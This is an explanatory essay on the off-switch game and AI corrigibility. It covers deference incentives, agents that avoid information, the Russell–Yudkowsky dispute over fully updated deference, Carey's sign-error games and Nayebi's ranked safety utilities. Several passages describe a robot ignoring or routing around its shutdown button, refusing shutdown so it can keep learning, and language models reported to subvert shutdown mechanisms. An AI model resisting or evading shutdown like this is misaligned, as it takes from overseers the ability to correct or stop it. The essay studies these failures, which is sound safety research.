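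Hadfield-Menell's most far-reaching doubt was about the game's assumption that R perfectly maximises expected utility. He admitted that what he and his colleagues were assuming about such agents was "quite unclear", and said it was probably a mistake to build systems that tend towards fully rational behaviour. He expected the field to move away from that design. If it does, the theorems about R will apply to real systems only to the extent that those systems still choose as R would.

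## Why the robot lets the human decide

In the example of the box of papers, R leaves its switch alone because waiting is worth 5, acting 2 and switching off 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the result does not depend on these numbers. If R maximises expected utility and H is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U_a is zero or more, R can never do better than to wait for her answer.

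### Measuring the incentive

They measure R's incentive to wait by Δ, the expected utility of w(a) minus that of the better of a and s. Acting is worth E[U_a] and switching off is worth 0. The value of waiting depends on H's policy, the probability π(U_a) that she allows the action. Averaging over R's belief gives

Δ = E[π(U_a) × U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}.

If Δ is positive, R strictly prefers to leave the decision to H. If Δ is negative, R prefers to act without her or switch itself off. If Δ is zero, waiting is as good as the best alternative. For the box of papers, Δ is 5 − 2 = 3. When lightning controls the power instead of H, waiting is worth 1, so Δ is 1 − 2 = −1.

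R's payoff is H's utility, so a positive Δ is also R's estimate of how much worse off H would be, on average, if R took the decision away from her.

### Theorem 1

A rational H lets R act when U_a is zero or more and switches it off when U_a is negative, so π(U_a) is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If R waits for her decision, the payoff is therefore the larger of U_a and 0. The table compares this payoff with those of R's other two moves.

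| | What waiting gains over acting | What waiting gains over switching off |
|---|---|---|
| The action is good (U_a above 0) | 0 | U_a |
| The action is bad (U_a below 0) | −U_a | 0 |

When U_a is negative, −U_a is positive and equals the size of the harm that H prevents. No entry in the table is negative, so waiting never turns out worse for H than acting or switching off, however wrong R's belief about U_a is.

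R's belief matters for the size of the incentive. We can split its expectations about the action into two parts:

G = Pr(U_a > 0) × E[U_a | U_a > 0]

L = Pr(U_a < 0) × E[−U_a | U_a < 0]

G is the probability that the action is good, multiplied by how good it is on average in those cases. L is the same for the harm. If R acts, it gets the good and the bad together, which is worth G − L. If it waits, H removes the bad cases, leaving G. Therefore

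Δ = G − max{G − L, 0} = min{L, G}.

The last step has two cases. If G is larger than L, acting is the better alternative to waiting, and waiting beats it by G − (G − L) = L, the harm that H would prevent. If L is larger, switching off is the better alternative, and waiting beats it by G, the benefit that H would allow. For the papers, G is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and L is 0.5 × 6 = 3, so Δ is 3, as before.

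Both parts of the paper's Theorem 1 follow from this formula. First, Δ is never negative, because G and L are never negative. Second, if R gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both G and L are positive, so Δ is positive and waiting is R's single best move. If R rules out either possibility, Δ is zero and R gains nothing by waiting.

The theorem also covers actions that R expects to be harmful. When the two values for the papers were 6 and −10, R did best to switch itself off if only lightning could stop it. With H at the switch, R does better to propose the action and wait, because H will allow it in the half of cases where it is worth 6, which makes waiting worth 3 on average. If H is rational, R therefore has no reason to disable its switch or to switch itself off.

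### A hotel booking

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) takes a worked example from Russell's 2019 book. R is H's personal assistant and must decide whether to book her into an expensive hotel. It doesn't know how much she would like this, and it considers every value of U_a between −40 and 60 equally likely.

The midpoint of the range is 10, so booking without asking is worth 10. Since 60 per cent of the range lies above zero, R expects a 60 per cent chance that H will approve. When she does, U_a is between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The formula gives the same result, because H has a 40 per cent chance of refusing and each refusal would avoid an average loss of 20, so L is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

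Neth then makes R much more confident. The belief is now uniform between −10 and 90, so R is 90 per cent sure that H would want the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.5. R still does better to ask, but Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5. This agrees with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who say that R should ask even when it is highly confident.

Both ranges are 100 wide, so R's belief is just as spread out in the second case as in the first, but it has moved upwards. A refusal is a quarter as likely and saves H a quarter as much on average (5 instead of 20), so the incentive is a sixteenth of what it was.

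### A normal belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, as R's belief. Two numbers describe it. The mean μ is R's best estimate of U_a, and the standard deviation σ says how far from that estimate the true value is likely to be. For a rational H, working out L and G for this curve gives

Δ = σ × φ(μ/σ) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, Φ is the area under it to the left of that point, and |μ| is the size of μ without its sign. The table gives some values.

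| Mean of R's belief | Δ when σ = 1 | Δ when σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.06 |

With a mean of 1, acting is worth 1 on average whatever the standard deviation, because outcomes above and below the mean cancel out. If R waits, they no longer cancel out, because H stops the action when it is bad and allows it when it is good. With a standard deviation of 1, there is a 16 per cent chance that the action is bad, and the average loss to H would then be about 0.53. With a standard deviation of 2, the chance rises to 31 per cent and the average loss to about 1.28. Waiting prevents these losses, so Δ rises from 0.08 to 0.40.

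R's incentive to let H decide shrinks as the mean moves away from zero, because R becomes surer of what H will say. At a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, H would refuse only about once in 740 cases, usually to avoid a small loss, so her answer would almost always match what R would have done anyway.

Δ, R's incentive to defer to H, is the same for a negative mean as for a positive mean of the same size. With a mean of −1, R's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off, and Δ measures the benefit of the actions H would unexpectedly allow. For a given standard deviation, the incentive is largest at a mean of zero, where R cannot tell which alternative is better.

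Uncertainty gives R an incentive to defer only if R is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If R's belief is uniform between 50 and 150, R is very unsure how much H will benefit, but Δ is zero because she would approve in every case. A uniform belief between −10 and 10 is much narrower, but gives a Δ of 2.5. Spreading R's belief out around the same mean can never reduce Δ, but it increases Δ only if it adds to the harm that H would prevent or the benefit that she would let through. A normal belief always gives some probability to both benefit and harm, so spreading it out always increases the incentive.

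### The value of free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe R's reasoning as exactly analogous to a theorem about information. A decision-maker who can learn something relevant without giving anything up should usually do so before choosing, and R learns from H's answer whether U_a is positive or negative.

The best-known proof is by the statistician I. J. Good. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse. We could work out the horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. Ayer asked why we should prefer to bet on the second probability if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good's answer in 1967 was that the extra evidence leads to better decisions on average. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar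 proof in an unpublished note in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954.

Suppose that an agent can choose between several acts, A_1, A_2 and so on. It can choose now, or first make an observation with possible results e_1, e_2 and so on. Good's theorem states that

Σ_k P(e_k) × max_j E[U(A_j) | e_k] ≥ max_j E[U(A_j)].

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the best single act if the agent chooses now. The left-hand side is the value of looking first. The agent picks the best act given each possible result, and the formula weights their values by how likely each result is.

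The proof is easiest to follow with numbers. In the table below, each entry for the box of papers is the probability of H's answer multiplied by the act's value if she gives that answer.

| | H would allow it | H would press the switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the box away | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Leave the box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best entry in each column | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Without information, R has to commit to one row, and the best row is worth 2. If R first learns the sign of U_a, it can take the best entry in each column, for a total of 5. The difference, 3, is Δ. Taking the best entry in every column can never give less than taking all the entries from one row, and it gives the same total only if a single row has a best entry in every column, in which case the information would not have changed R's decision. When H is rational, R's incentive to defer equals the value to R of learning the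 sign of U_a.

Theorem 1 is stronger than Good's theorem in one respect. Good showed only that looking first is at least as good in expectation. True information can still mislead, as when a gambler learns that it will rain, backs the horse that usually runs best in the rain, and loses. But a rational H's answer never misleads R about whether the action is good, so R does at least as well by waiting in every case.

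In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms makes explicit some assumptions behind the proof of Good's theorem. Making the observation must not itself reduce utility, and it must not make the options worse or unavailable. Costello violates the second assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he tests a match by lighting it, which leaves it useless when he needs it. For R, this means that asking about the hotel must not take so long that the last room is booked. Neth adds that the proposal must not change what H wants.

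The other assumptions are about the agent. It must be sure that it will update by conditionalization, which means that after learning something, it gives each claim the probability it previously gave that claim on the supposition that what it has learned is true. In the study, R would go from a 50 per cent probability that H wants the papers to certainty once she pressed the switch. The agent must also be sure that it will then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and then picks the worst act available. Someone who expects to do that has good reason to avoid new information.

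### Agents that refuse information

Neth's first objection to the off-switch game concerns its assumptions that R maximises expected utility and is certain to conditionalize. If either assumption fails, R may prefer not to learn what H wants, and then nothing guarantees that it will defer. Neth considers three kinds of agent for which this could happen.

The first kind gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst possible outcome. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) is p², for example, a 50 per cent chance of gaining 1 adds 0.25 rather than 0.5. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye gives such an agent a choice between two gambles, here called mild and bold.

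| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild gamble | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bold gamble | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The agent gives the mild gamble a value of (1/2)² + (1/6)² ≈ 0.28 and the bold gamble a value of −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.14, so it chooses the mild one. Now suppose it can find out, with no deduction from its payoff, whether state 3 has been ruled out. If it has, the probabilities of states 1 and 2 rise to 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent switches to the bold gamble, which is now worth about 1.22 compared with 1.11 for the mild one. If state 3 is true, both gambles yield 0. Looking would therefore give the agent the same payoffs as the bold gamble, which it currently values less than the mild one, so it prefers not to look.

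The news is true, but in state 1 it leads the agent to lose 1 when it could have won 2. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) argues that looking for more evidence can be irrational when the gains don't make up for the risk of being misled this way.

Agents of the second kind have imprecise probabilities. Suppose a fair coin has landed, and the agent can take a bet that pays 2 if it is heads and loses 1 if it is tails. The bet is worth 0.5. A bent coin has also landed, and the agent knows only that its chance of heads was between 10 and 90 per cent. The agent can now learn, for free, whether the two coins landed the same way up. Either answer would make its probability for heads on the fair coin range from 10 to 90 per cent, because the fair coin shows heads exactly when the bent one does if they match, and exactly when the bent one shows tails if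 they don't. A cautious agent that judges a bet by its lowest expected utility within the range would then value this one at 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 and turn it down. Before learning anything, it can see that either answer would make it turn down a good bet, so it would rather not know. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues more generally that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision rules.

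The third kind maximises expected utility and has precise probabilities, but isn't sure that it will respond correctly to what it learns. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth describes a race between two horses, A and B, that are equally likely to win. A correct bet wins 1 dollar and a wrong one loses 2, so without more information it is best not to bet. A has a 3/4 chance of winning if it rains, and B has the same chance if the sun shines. Someone who hears an accurate forecast and bets accordingly can expect to gain 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 dollars.

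Suppose, though, that this person thinks there is some probability q of getting muddled after the forecast and betting on the less likely horse. A muddled bet is worth 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 2 = −1.25, so listening is worth 0.25 − 1.5q, which is negative when q is more than 1/6. The person's doubt beforehand then makes it rational to ignore the forecast, even if they would in fact update perfectly every time.

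### How far the objection reaches

Neth gives reasons to expect all three kinds among AI systems. Risk-weighted theories may describe many people's preferences better than expected utility does, and we might want machines that pay special attention to the worst case. Imprecise probabilities are attractive when there isn't enough information to justify precise ones. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, and even approximating it can be intractable. He adds that an advanced AI would know that it is a physical system whose updating could go wrong, so it should not be completely certain that it will conditionalize.

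Neth credits an anonymous referee with an obvious reply, that we don't have to build agents that follow unusual decision theories. If such agents are dangerous, we could accept machines that are less sensitive to risk and ambiguity than we are. Neth calls this reasonable, but answers that many people care about risk and ambiguity and may want AI agents to share those attitudes, so giving this up would be a significant loss. That seems true, but the loss may be worth accepting for a machine that lets people switch it off.

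The reply works less well against agents that doubt their own updating, because a designer can't just leave such doubts out. An agent could be certain that its updating never fails, but it would probably be wrong. The requirement seems somewhat weaker than perfect conditionalization, however. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds if the agent trusts its future beliefs, meaning that, on the supposition that it will later give a claim a probability of 70 per cent, it gives the claim that probability now. An agent with a rough method of updating could meet this condition if it had no reason to expect biased results, but the gambler who expects to get muddled does not meet it.

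These cases may not even apply to the off-switch game, because in each of them the agent learns something and then makes another choice, whereas in the original game H's answer is final. Neth says in a footnote that this depends on how we interpret the game. His argument from information aversion applies if R hears H's answer and then decides for itself what to do. If her answer takes effect automatically, the remaining danger he sees is that it may not reflect what she really wants, which is his second objection.

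If H's answer takes effect automatically and H is rational, Theorem 1 holds under much weaker assumptions than expected utility maximization. Waiting turns out at least as well as acting or switching off in every case, so R is willing to wait under any decision theory that never ranks an option below one it equals or beats in every case. Risk-weighted expected utility meets this condition, and so does the cautious rule in the coin example. R's doubts about its own updating don't matter either, because the outcome doesn't depend on what R believes after H answers.

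Even if R gets a second choice, a risk-weighted R has no reason to avoid asking a rational H about a single action. The agent in Ye's example refused the news because it still would not have known whether it was in state 1 or state 2, and the two gambles did best in different states. After H approves an action, R knows that going ahead is at least as good as switching off, however much weight it gives the worst case. The same is true of an R with imprecise probabilities. Neth's examples of these agents come from decision theory in general, and they would matter more in a game where R could choose among several actions or learned less from H's answer.

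The remaining case is an R that doubts its own updating. Suppose R must decide what to do after hearing H's answer about the papers, and thinks there is a probability q that it will take a yes for a no and a no for a yes. If it does, it will throw the box away only when she wants it, which is worth 0.5 × (−6) = −3. Asking is therefore worth 5 × (1 − q) − 3q = 5 − 8q, compared with 2 for acting at once, so R would rather not ask if q is above 3/8. That is a lot of self-doubt, but much less would be enough in a case like the second hotel booking, where asking was worth only 0.5 more than acting.

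Ye proposes a general remedy for agents that would otherwise avoid information. He argues that more evidence is always worth having for an agent that is certain to follow the plan that looked best before the evidence came in. For R, that plan is to go ahead if H says yes and stop if she says no. If the switch works and R cannot disable it after making its proposal, H decides whether R goes ahead, whatever R has come to believe, so R doesn't need the willpower to stick to the plan.

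## The robot's goal and its uncertainty about it

Theorem 1 relies on the premises that R's goal is to serve H and that R thinks the proposed action could turn out either good or bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build both premises into the game.

### A robot with a slightly different goal

Suppose R's payoff from the action is V_a, which may differ from H's utility U_a. H is still rational and decides by U_a. If R waits, it receives V_a if H allows the action and 0 if she presses the switch. Waiting is then better for R than acting if V_a is negative, on average, in the cases where H would press the switch. Waiting is better than switching itself off if V_a is positive, on average, in the cases where H would allow the action. When V_a equals U_a, both conditions hold as long as R is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

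In the box of papers example, throwing the box away is worth 10 or −6 to H with equal probability. Suppose a waste company pays R's maker a commission for every box, and the maker has built R to add the commission to H's utility. With a commission of 4, R's payoffs are 14 and −2, so acting is worth 6, waiting is worth 7, and R still waits. With a commission of 8, the payoffs are 18 and 2, so acting is worth 10, waiting is worth 9, and R throws the box away without asking. R stops waiting when the commission exceeds 6, because it then outweighs the harm to H in R's payoff.

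So the first premise doesn't have to hold exactly. R only needs to agree with H, on average, that stopping is better in the cases where she would stop it. The coffee robot doesn't meet this condition because it loses coffee whenever somebody switches it off, whatever the reason.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build a robot with even roughly the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this between Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's first doubt is about training. Developers train modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them to score better on some target, and this process has no obvious place for an instruction to maximise H's utility, whatever that utility is.

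Russell replied that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program directly. He pointed out that AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, still uses old-fashioned search through possible moves. Yudkowsky accepted this for clear goals in artificial environments, but said that nobody knows how to direct such a system at things in the outside world. For example, a developer can score a system on what a webcam shows, but this is different from giving it a goal about the paperclips in front of the webcam. The difficulty seems at least as great for H's wishes, which no camera can show.

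Tests of language-model agents give little reason to think that developers have already built a robot like R. Potapov (2026) notes in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* that some of the most capable models have occasionally subverted a shutdown mechanism when a task was incomplete. R would instead take the shutdown as evidence that H did not want it to continue. Subverting a shutdown does not show that a model has a goal of preserving itself, and *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes this point about its own tests. It also does not show whether the model is uncertain about people's wishes in the way that R is.

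### A robot that is certain

Now suppose that R does have the right goal but is certain that U_a has a particular value, u. Acting is then worth u, and waiting is worth u multiplied by the probability π(u) that H allows the action. The definition of Δ, the incentive to defer, becomes

Δ = π(u) × u − max{u, 0}.

If u is zero or more, acting is the best alternative to waiting, and

Δ = π(u) × u − u = −u × (1 − π(u)).

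If u is negative, switching off is the best alternative, and

Δ = π(u) × u.

Neither expression can be positive, so a robot that is certain of U_a never gains by deferring. Suppose R is sure that the papers are clutter, worth 10 to throw away, and H presses the switch by mistake 5 per cent of the time. Then Δ is −10 × 0.05 = −0.5, and R throws them away without asking. If R is sure that H wants the papers, so that throwing them away is worth −6, and H would let them go by mistake 5 per cent of the time, Δ is −6 × 0.05 = −0.3, and R switches itself off without proposing anything.

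Δ reaches zero only if H is certain to make the right decision, apart from the trivial case where u is zero. Corollary 1 of the paper therefore states that, for a robot certain of U_a, waiting is optimal if and only if H is rational. Even then, waiting is only as good as the alternative, so R is indifferent to its switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not find the corollary surprising. If R knows exactly what H wants and can do everything she can, her decision can only make things worse. But the corollary is about what R believes, and R can be certain and wrong. If H wants the papers and presses the switch, a robot that was certain they were clutter can only conclude that she made a mistake.

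Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, shows how much a little doubt changes this. Suppose H gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time in either direction. If R starts with a 10 per cent probability that she wants the papers, the probability after a press is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68.

If R's initial probability is 0.1 per cent, a press raises it to only about 2 per cent. If the initial probability is zero, it stays at zero however many times she presses.

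R also stops asking H well before it is certain whether she wants the papers. When H makes these mistakes, R does better to act without asking her if it thinks the probability that she wants the papers is below about 8 per cent.

Uncertainty alone is also not enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in a standard decision problem, an agent that is unsure of its reward function can replace all the possibilities with their average and behave exactly as before. An R that gives equal probabilities to 10 and −6, but thinks it can never find out which is right, behaves just like an R that is certain of 2. The argument for averaging assumes that the agent cannot learn more about its reward. With an off switch, R can learn more, provided that it treats a press as evidence about what H wants.

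### The price of extra uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why a designer should not make R as uncertain as possible. They imagine a designer who programs R for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how U_a varies among customers, and she expects each customer to give R a noisy indication of their own U_a. She could strengthen R's incentive to defer by making R believe that these indications are less reliable than they are, but R would then make poor use of what its customer tells it.

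Suppose H has several boxes in her study, and exactly one of them is clutter. Throwing that one away is worth 10, and throwing away any other is worth −6. R can pick one box and either throw it away or propose to do so. H has made a passing remark that has an 80 per cent chance of pointing to the right box. The results below assume that she judges every proposal correctly.

| How R treats the remark | Value to H, two boxes | Δ, two boxes | Value to H, four boxes | Δ, four boxes |
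|---|---|---|---|---|
| As certainly right, so it acts without asking | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 | 0 |
| As right 80 per cent of the time | 8 | 1.2 | 8 | 1.2 |
| As worthless | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Δ in the table is R's incentive to ask, as R calculates it. An R that ignores the remark has a stronger incentive to ask, but it proposes a box at random, and with four boxes H usually has to stop it. Stopping it prevents the harm but leaves the clutter. Ignoring the remark lowers the value H gets by 3 and raises the incentive by 1.8 with two boxes, while with four it lowers the value by 5.5 and raises the incentive by only 1.3.

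Unnecessary doubt can also leave H worse off with a single box if she makes mistakes. Suppose R has good reason to be 97 per cent sure that the box is clutter, and H answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time. Throwing the box away at once is worth 9.52 on average, while asking is worth about 9.21, because her mistakes lose more value than her corrections save. If a designer had programmed R to be only 80 per cent sure, it would ask anyway, and H would lose about 0.31 on average.

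Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in a version of their game where R's belief and the noise in H's indications both follow normal distributions. The average value to H is highest when R is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Beyond that point, more uncertainty strengthens R's incentive to defer to H but lowers the value. When R has more actions to choose from, the same incentive comes with a larger loss of value to H. They conclude that an agent will be difficult to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

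The second premise is therefore that R is uncertain to the right degree. Statisticians call such beliefs calibrated, meaning that the things R considers 80 per cent likely turn out to be true 80 per cent of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also lists calibrated uncertainty among the conditions for the result. Commercial pressure probably pushes robots towards overconfidence, because customers notice straight away if a robot asks too many questions but may not notice that it is overconfident until they need to stop it.

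### When the robot has learned all it can

Even a well-calibrated R becomes less uncertain as it learns, so its incentive to defer shrinks. If its belief is normal with a mean of 1, halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts Δ from 0.08 to 0.004. MIRI's objection, called fully updated deference, is that once R has learned everything it can from H, it no longer has any reason to let her decide, even though she needs the switch at that point if R is wrong about what she wants.

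The objection also applies before R has finished learning, because R can anticipate what will happen. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that has three theories about what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI rules out blue, leaving two equally likely theories. If it picks one, it expects to get half of the maximum value. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they really want, which may overlap with the AI's goal. CHAI argues that the AI should accept being off if people would achieve more than half of the maximum by the AI's own standard. With a million theories left instead of two, a tiny overlap would be enough for it to accept.

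MIRI points out that the AI can also refuse to be switched off, find out which theory is right and then act on it. Suppose people would achieve 60 per cent of the maximum without the AI, and that finding out would use up 5 per cent. Staying on is then worth 95 per cent whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, compared with 60 per cent for being off. The AI is therefore certain that staying on is better, even though it is unsure what people want. In the off-switch game, this means it is certain of the sign of U_a, so it has nothing to gain by deferring.

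A designer can't easily avoid this by making the AI believe that it will never learn more. The AI defers to people because it thinks their decisions reflect its true goal. But if they do, the AI can learn about the goal by observing those decisions. If they don't, the AI can't learn from people, but it has no reason to defer to them either.

Russell's main reply is that the example assumes its own conclusion. The AI ends up certain of something terrible only because somebody gave it a prior that assigns zero probability to every human wish except these three. An AI with a broad prior would not rule out what people actually want. He also argues that continuing to observe is an action the AI can propose. If there is any chance that people would object, for instance because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, it has the usual reason to ask them. If observing is guaranteed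 to be harmless, he sees no problem.

One reply is that fully updated deference is harmless if R has learned correctly. If R knew H's utility function and all the relevant facts, it would override her only when she was about to make a mistake, and she would be better off by her own standard. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect rule for learning human preferences would produce an AI that people could safely leave running. But he says this would solve a different problem, because people still could not switch the AI off or correct the rule if a line of it was wrong.

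Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone can write such a rule. The AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. He expects that with any rule people currently know how to state, the AI's average estimate at that point would be far from real human values. Russell is more optimistic about the rule. He rejects the idea that learning people's preferences only moves the problem up a level, and compares it to finding the square root of a number with a trillion digits, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but this does not mean that anyone knows the rule.

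They also disagree about how close R's estimate must be to the true utility function. Russell suggests that if an AI maximised a utility function 0.1 per cent different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value. Whether he is right depends on what "0.1 per cent different" means. If R's estimate is never off by more than ε for any outcome, the outcome R chooses can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because R may overrate its choice by ε and underrate the best outcome by ε. But if R's estimate is right for almost all outcomes and badly wrong for a few, a powerful maximiser may well choose one of those few, because it looks for the outcomes with the highest estimates.

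Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that people cannot correct. Russell's argument works if this cannot happen; otherwise Yudkowsky's does. The off-switch game cannot settle the disagreement because it takes R's belief as given and doesn't model how R formed it.

### A sign error with a probability of 0.1

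A programming mistake can also give R such a model. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through several small games in which R has the right method for learning about H but may have an error in its reward function. At each step, H recommends an action and R decides whether to follow it.

R can take a safe course, worth 1 to H, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky course is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only H knows which. A correctly programmed R uses H's recommendations to learn about θ. But with probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and R calculates the value of the risky course as 2 + 52θ. R doesn't know that this might have happened.

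To the faulty R, the risky course seems to be worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so R takes the risky course whatever H recommends. In 5 per cent of cases, R is faulty and θ is 1, and H loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The most she can get in the other 95 per cent of cases is 2, which contributes at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative whatever she does.

Carey then adds a shutdown button, which H can press after R has started on the risky course but before the harm occurs. Shutting down is worth 0. The table shows the outcomes of this game and several variations.

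| Version of the game | What the faulty R does when H wants it to shut down | Expected value to H |
|---|---|---|
| R decides whether to obey the button | Ignores the order | Negative |
| The programmers hard-code R to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 with a simple policy |
| R is hard-coded but can route around the button | Avoids the button | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working R | 0 |
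| As above, with a reward that makes up for what R loses by shutting down, and a small cost to avoiding the button | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same reward, with a small benefit to avoiding the button | Avoids the button | Negative |

In the first version, the button makes no difference. The faulty R is unsure about θ, but it is sure that carrying on is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0, so if H presses the button, R concludes that she has made one of her rare mistakes. Its prior over θ leaves it with no uncertainty about whether H would be right to shut it down, so by Theorem 1 it has no positive incentive to defer.

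Hard-coding helps because R then shuts down when told to, whatever it believes. H can recommend the safe course and order a shutdown if R takes the risky one anyway. A working R follows her recommendation, which is worth 1, and a faulty R shuts down, which is worth 0, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The benefit disappears if R can reach the same result without passing through the point where the button works, because the faulty R then takes that route and the expected loss is again 2.5.

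The last two rows of the table concern a simple form of indifference. It works if avoiding the button leaves R even trivially worse off, and fails if R ends up even trivially better off. Carey suggests that R might find a use for the button's parts, which would be enough of a gain to make the scheme fail.

Carey expects that a wrong prior or a problematic discount rate could cause similar failures. Such mistakes are also hard to test for from inside the same model. Smitha Milli and others had proposed that R should follow H's orders for a while, check whether its model predicts them, and defer to her permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey imagines an R that treats a better action and a worse one as a single action. H always chooses the better one, so R's predictions look perfect. When the trial period ends, R performs the worse one every time.

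Designers could try to prevent this by giving R uncertainty about everything that might matter, but exact reasoning about every possible world and value function is intractable, so they would have to rely on approximations, which might contain mistakes. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for people to verify rigorously. Even if R's reward function or prior is wrong, R should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a small incentive to keep it. MIRI likewise argues in *New paper*, its announcement of Carey's work, that a system that learns its utility function still needs additional lines of defence.

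Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, has defended the original work against this criticism. He accepts that misspecification is a real problem, but says that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. As far as he knows, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors never believed that their framework solved corrigibility under the assumptions Carey introduced. He sees CIRL and strict corrigibility as two extremes, the first focused on maximising human reward and the second on never doing the wrong thing, even if the model is mistaken. He thinks that practical approaches will need some of both.

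The published record supports Gleave's account of what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claimed. They name the effects of model misspecification as a topic for future work and recommend an "appropriate" level of uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell also told Filan that assistance games help researchers compare solutions by how brittle they are and how well they tolerate people's mistakes. This does not weaken Carey's examples, though, because people want a shutdown button mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong, and R's uncertainty about H's wishes is one of the things that can go wrong.

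### Ranking deference above the task

The alternative is to give R a reason to defer that doesn't depend on what it believes about H's wishes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces R's single goal with five separate utilities.

| Rank | What the utility measures | Its values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 if R chooses w(a), −1 if it chooses a or s |
| 2 | Access to the switch | 0 if R's move does not change the expected chance that the switch works, down to −1 if it does |
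| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything R tells H is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 if R's move does not affect how well a range of other goals can be met, down to −1 if it does |
| 5 | The task | Between −B and B |

R maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ that fall from the first to the last. The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that no gain lower down can make up for a loss higher up. For deference, the condition is

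α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

Suppose that B is 10 and that the weights for truthfulness, low impact and the task are 22, 21 and 1. If R acts without asking, it can gain at most 2 × 22 = 44 on truthfulness, 21 on low impact and 20 on the task, or 85 in total. It can't gain anything on access to the switch, because waiting leaves the switch in working order. Acting also changes the deference score from +1 to −1, a loss of 2α₁. If α₁ is 43, the loss is 86, more than the 85 it could gain, so R always waits.

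This R waits even if it is certain that the papers are clutter and knows that H presses the switch by mistake 5 per cent of the time. R still loses 0.5 on the task by asking, as in Corollary 1, but it would lose 86 on deference by acting. Nayebi proves that the result holds whatever H and R each know and however often H errs. Fully updated deference is no longer a problem either, since R's reason to wait does not weaken as it learns.

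*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also tries to fit shutdown into the assistance game, by adding a shutdown instruction to every act R can choose. Utilities are non-Archimedean if no amount of a lesser good adds up to a greater one. Nayebi gets the same effect with ordinary numbers, but only because the task utility has a limit. If the task could be worth 1,000 instead of 10, weights chosen for a limit of 10 would no longer guarantee that R waits.

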